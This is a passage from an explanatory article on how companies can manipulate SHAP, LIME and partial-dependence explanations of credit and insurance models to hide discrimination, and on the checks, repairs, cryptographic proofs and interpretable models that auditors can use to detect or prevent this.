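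Comparing the reference score behind an explanation with applicants' real scores would help detect manipulation. SHAP attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the reference score, so anyone can work out the reference score from a single letter. The rejected applicant scored 45, with attributions of −4 for income, +4 for debt and −12 for age. These total −12, which implies a reference score of 57, but the bank's applicants average 67. The same calculation would expose the sample of young applicants, whose average is 55. It would not expose the biased sampling by Laberge and colleagues, which keeps the reference outputs close to the real ones. An honest bank might also have an unusual reference score because it compares applicants only with successful ones.

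### Why honest explanations disagree

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four attribution methods to one person's prediction from an income model. SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the decision) ranked the ninth feature highest. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

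Such disagreements cause false alarms. Suppose one company in 20 manipulates its explanations, and a consistency check flags 80% of these companies but also 30% of the honest ones. Only about one in eight flagged companies would have manipulated its explanations.

### Four checks in order

Disagreement between global and local explanations is stronger evidence of manipulation once the auditor has ruled out other causes. The checks below start with the data because the later checks depend on it.

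| Check | Access the auditor needs | An attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the reference sample independently | The full records, or comparable data from elsewhere | Any change to the model |
| Recompute the global explanation from local ones | Explanations for people the auditor chooses | A falsified model that produces both levels |
| Compare methods that use off-data points with methods that don't | Queries to the model, and genuine data | A false rule list for an unaltered model |
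| Test predictions on real and off-data inputs | Queries with any input the auditor likes | A different model in daily use |

Examiners get better protection by drawing the sample themselves than by running the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wald tests on a sample from the company, since those tests compare only outputs. Drawing the sample doesn't help if the company first edited its whole database or grouped everyone's ages into ranges. Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend testing with an independent dataset that the examiner chooses.

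For the second check, the auditor has to average over the same kind of population as the company did and treat signs the same way. Even a correct average close to zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proves that a small average justifies dropping a feature if the analyst computes it over an extended set of inputs, in which each feature varies independently of the others. This set includes inputs outside the real data, so the auditor would have to query the model and not just collect letters.

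The motor insurance example shows why the third check is not enough without the fourth. One insurer hides an age penalty with compensating outputs. A second, honest insurer ignores age and predicts a 30% chance of a claim for anyone with a new licence and about 16.7% for anyone with a long-held one. Both insurers have the same customers as before.

| | Insurer that hides an age penalty | Insurer that uses only the licence |
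|---|---|---|
| PD curve, young and older | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.22 |
| Average output for real young and older drivers | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 |
| Output for a real older driver with a new licence | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Output for an older driver with a long-held licence | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| The same driver with age set to 20 | 0.133 | 0.167 |

Both PD curves are flat, and both insurers predict more claims for real young drivers than for older ones, so the third check flags both. Telling the insurers apart requires individual predictions. Among real customers with new licences, only the first insurer predicts more claims for young drivers. The off-data query in the last row also exposes the first insurer, and an ICE plot would show the same drop for every driver with a long-held licence.

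An auditor can also expose a false rule list by testing predictions. If the auditor changes only the rejected applicant's age, from 22 to 30, the score rises from 45 to 60, which a rule about credit history can't explain. But if the bank stores age in two columns, the auditor has to change both at once, since the model may use only the second.

### Repairs to LIME and SHAP

Several groups have tried to make the explanation methods harder to fool. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed a way to detect the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a model gives harmless answers to artificial inputs. The auditor collects real records and the model's decisions about them. For each new input, an algorithm finds the nearest real records and computes

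$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision as the new input, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those with a different one. A low score means that the decision doesn't fit its surroundings. The auditor then measures how far the scores of LIME's or SHAP's artificial inputs fall below those of real people. The table shows this drop for models with and without the attack.

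| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 separates the two groups. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, so a threshold in that range might not work on a fourth dataset. LIME's artificial inputs are so unlike real people that even an unaltered model looks suspicious.

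A second algorithm repairs the explanation by discarding artificial inputs with very low scores and generating replacements. On COMPAS, one attack reduced the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model really used from 0.31 to 0.10 on the researchers' scale, and the repair restored it to 0.31. Both algorithms need only the model's final decisions. Carmichael and Scheirer tested them against the original attack but did not test them against a developer who knew about the defence.

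Another approach is to generate more realistic inputs. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives a reference person at distance *D* from the person being explained the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. With a small σ, SHAP mostly mixes the features of similar people, and detectors became significantly worse at recognising the mixed inputs as artificial. When the researchers repeated the COMPAS attack on 10 people, the harmless feature no longer affected the explanation, and race had a higher relative attribution than with ordinary SHAP.

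But comparing people only with similar people changes what the explanation measures. If all the close neighbours of the bank's 22-year-old applicant are under 25, the attribution for age is zero, just as it was with the bank's doctored sample. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that an attribution could even change sign in a model of bicycle rentals. On one hot day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution because warmer days generally have more rentals, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one because, among similarly hot days, rentals fall slightly as temperature rises. Both attributions are correct, so an auditor who compared them would find another disagreement that did not come from manipulation.

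Knockoff imputation replaces missing features with synthetic copies called knockoffs. The analyst generates them so that swapping any set of features for their copies leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. In theory, no detector could then tell artificial inputs from real ones. On the German credit data, the attack made ordinary SHAP rank loan payments first, but SHAP with ten knockoffs per applicant revealed the importance of gender for most people. However, the copies depend on all of a person's features, including those that SHAP should treat as unknown, so the attributions are likely to be too small.

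Knockoffs are the only repair discussed here that has been tested on a global explanation. The test used SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among its features by Shapley values (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*). In simulated data with four features, an attack kept ordinary SAGE from ranking the sensitive feature first once the correlation between features reached 0.5. With knockoffs, SAGE exposed the feature at every correlation from 0 to 0.9. This doesn't show that knockoffs would protect PD plots, which Xin and colleagues manipulated at a correlation of only 0.3.

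*SHLIME* combines the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, its explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then gradually became less accurate. The researchers used detectors built for LIME or SHAP and acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Another weakness is that if an attack drives either value to zero, the product is also zero, whereas an average would keep half of the other value. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example in which averaging several explanations of an image resisted an attack aimed at one of them.

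All of these repairs assume that the auditor has genuine reference data. None would catch a bank that had altered its applicants' debts.

### How much an outsider can establish

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the company and the recipient have opposing interests. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and often the reference data, and there is no single correct explanation to judge the result against. An examiner has to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it. They argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly.

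This argument is strong against explanations that the company computes, but weaker against those the auditor computes. Bordt and colleagues accept that direct tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but it matters to them that the examiner designs and runs the tests. An auditor's own PD and ICE plots would meet that condition.

Detecting manipulation is much harder for people without query access. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proved that nobody can detect a lie from a single explanation. For any decision, the company can invent a model that ignores the discriminatory features but gives the person the same result, and explain that model instead. Such models are easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models without those features give the required answer.

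To expose the deception, a user has to find two people with the same legitimate features but different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard this is with 30 neural networks trained on German credit data. Changing a profile's sex and marital status, which form a single feature, reversed 0.27% of decisions. Changing this together with employment, age and foreign status reversed 4.25%. If each pair of profiles exposes the deception with probability *p*, the number of pairs that keeps the chance of missing it below α is

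$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The paper gives 160 pairs for all four features and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone, which match an α of 0.1%. At its stated confidence of 99%, 107 and 1,704 pairs would be enough. Even these are too many for one applicant, especially if the company limits queries, but testing them is easy for a regulator with direct access. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because a regulator that stopped after 107 pairs would have a 75% chance of missing the effect of sex and marital status. At 0.27%, that effect could change the outcome for 270 of the bank's 100,000 yearly applicants.

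Pooling many people's letters may not help either. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who sees only decisions and their local explanations. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other people it should apply to, and in data with many features there are usually too few. Suppose an explanation covers people within a range that includes half the population on each of 20 independent features. It then applies to about one person in a million, so among 100,000 applicants the auditor would probably find nobody else to test it on. Auditing becomes possible when each explanation covers a reasonably large region. A global surrogate covers everyone, so its accuracy is far easier to test.

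Popoola and Sheppard go further and regard the barrier as permanent. They argue that without causal assumptions, observational data can't show whether a model's reasoning is fair. They also credit Anders and colleagues with proving that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem only concerns how freely a classifier's gradients can change while its outputs on real data stay the same. An auditor who can change one input and watch the output has more than observational data, but still needs assumptions about how age affects income or credit history outside the model.

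### What cryptographic proofs certify

The four checks can't establish that the company shows the auditor the same model that it uses for customers. ExpProof, a cryptographic system by Yadav and colleagues, addresses this gap. The company commits to a model in advance, and each zero-knowledge proof certifies that both the prediction and its LIME explanation came from that model. The company could then no longer invent a new model for each person, the way it does in the attack by Le Merrer and Trédan.

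The proofs don't certify that the committed model is free of manipulation. If the bank commits to a network that it has retrained to give innocuous explanations, every proof will be valid even though the explanations are misleading. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further proof of the training process. A model with a hidden detector would also pass, although a separate detector might be noticeable because ExpProof assumes that the model's architecture is public.

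ExpProof covers local explanations, but an auditor could use it to build a verified global one. If the auditor chose 1,000 people, averaging their LIME explanations would give a correct summary of those explanations under the committed model and settings. With one version of LIME, the company would need about 20 hours on the researchers' server to produce proofs for the 1,000 letters, and the auditor could check them all in two minutes. These times are for small networks with two layers of 16 units and explanations based on 300 artificial people. Larger models would probably take longer.

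Other researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs that a confidential model is accurate or meets a fairness criterion. Such a proof would suit the approach Bordt and colleagues recommend, because it tests the model's behaviour without relying on an explanation.

### Repair the explanations or require interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand, not on black boxes with explanations attached. A simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that was right everywhere could replace the model. Where society is unwilling to give a company any discretion, Bordt and colleagues similarly see no alternative to banning black boxes in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

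By contrast, Baniecki and Biecek point to successful uses of explanations in autonomous driving and drug discovery, and to their value in studying large models such as the game-playing system AlphaZero. They write that people who would keep complex models still disagree about whether to patch the explanation methods or train the models to be more robust. Bordt and colleagues also see a use for post-hoc explanations when everyone involved wants the same thing, as in debugging, and concede that restricting high-risk systems to simple models may impede innovation.

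Readable models also have weaknesses. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research that had tested them against an adversary. The example loan model in Anders and colleagues' work was linear and had only three weights, yet a redundant feature for taxes pushed gender to the bottom of the ranking. A true description of a model also doesn't rule out discrimination. If the bank actually used the credit-history rule from the ten-person example, it would still reject four of the five younger applicants and only one of the five older ones.

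The case for a readable model is still strong when a loan decision is based on a few meaningful features, because such a model would make most attacks on explanations pointless. If the bank published its formula, the rejected applicant could calculate 50 + 36 − 26 − 15 = 45 and see the age penalty without relying on reference data, an explanation method or an auditor.
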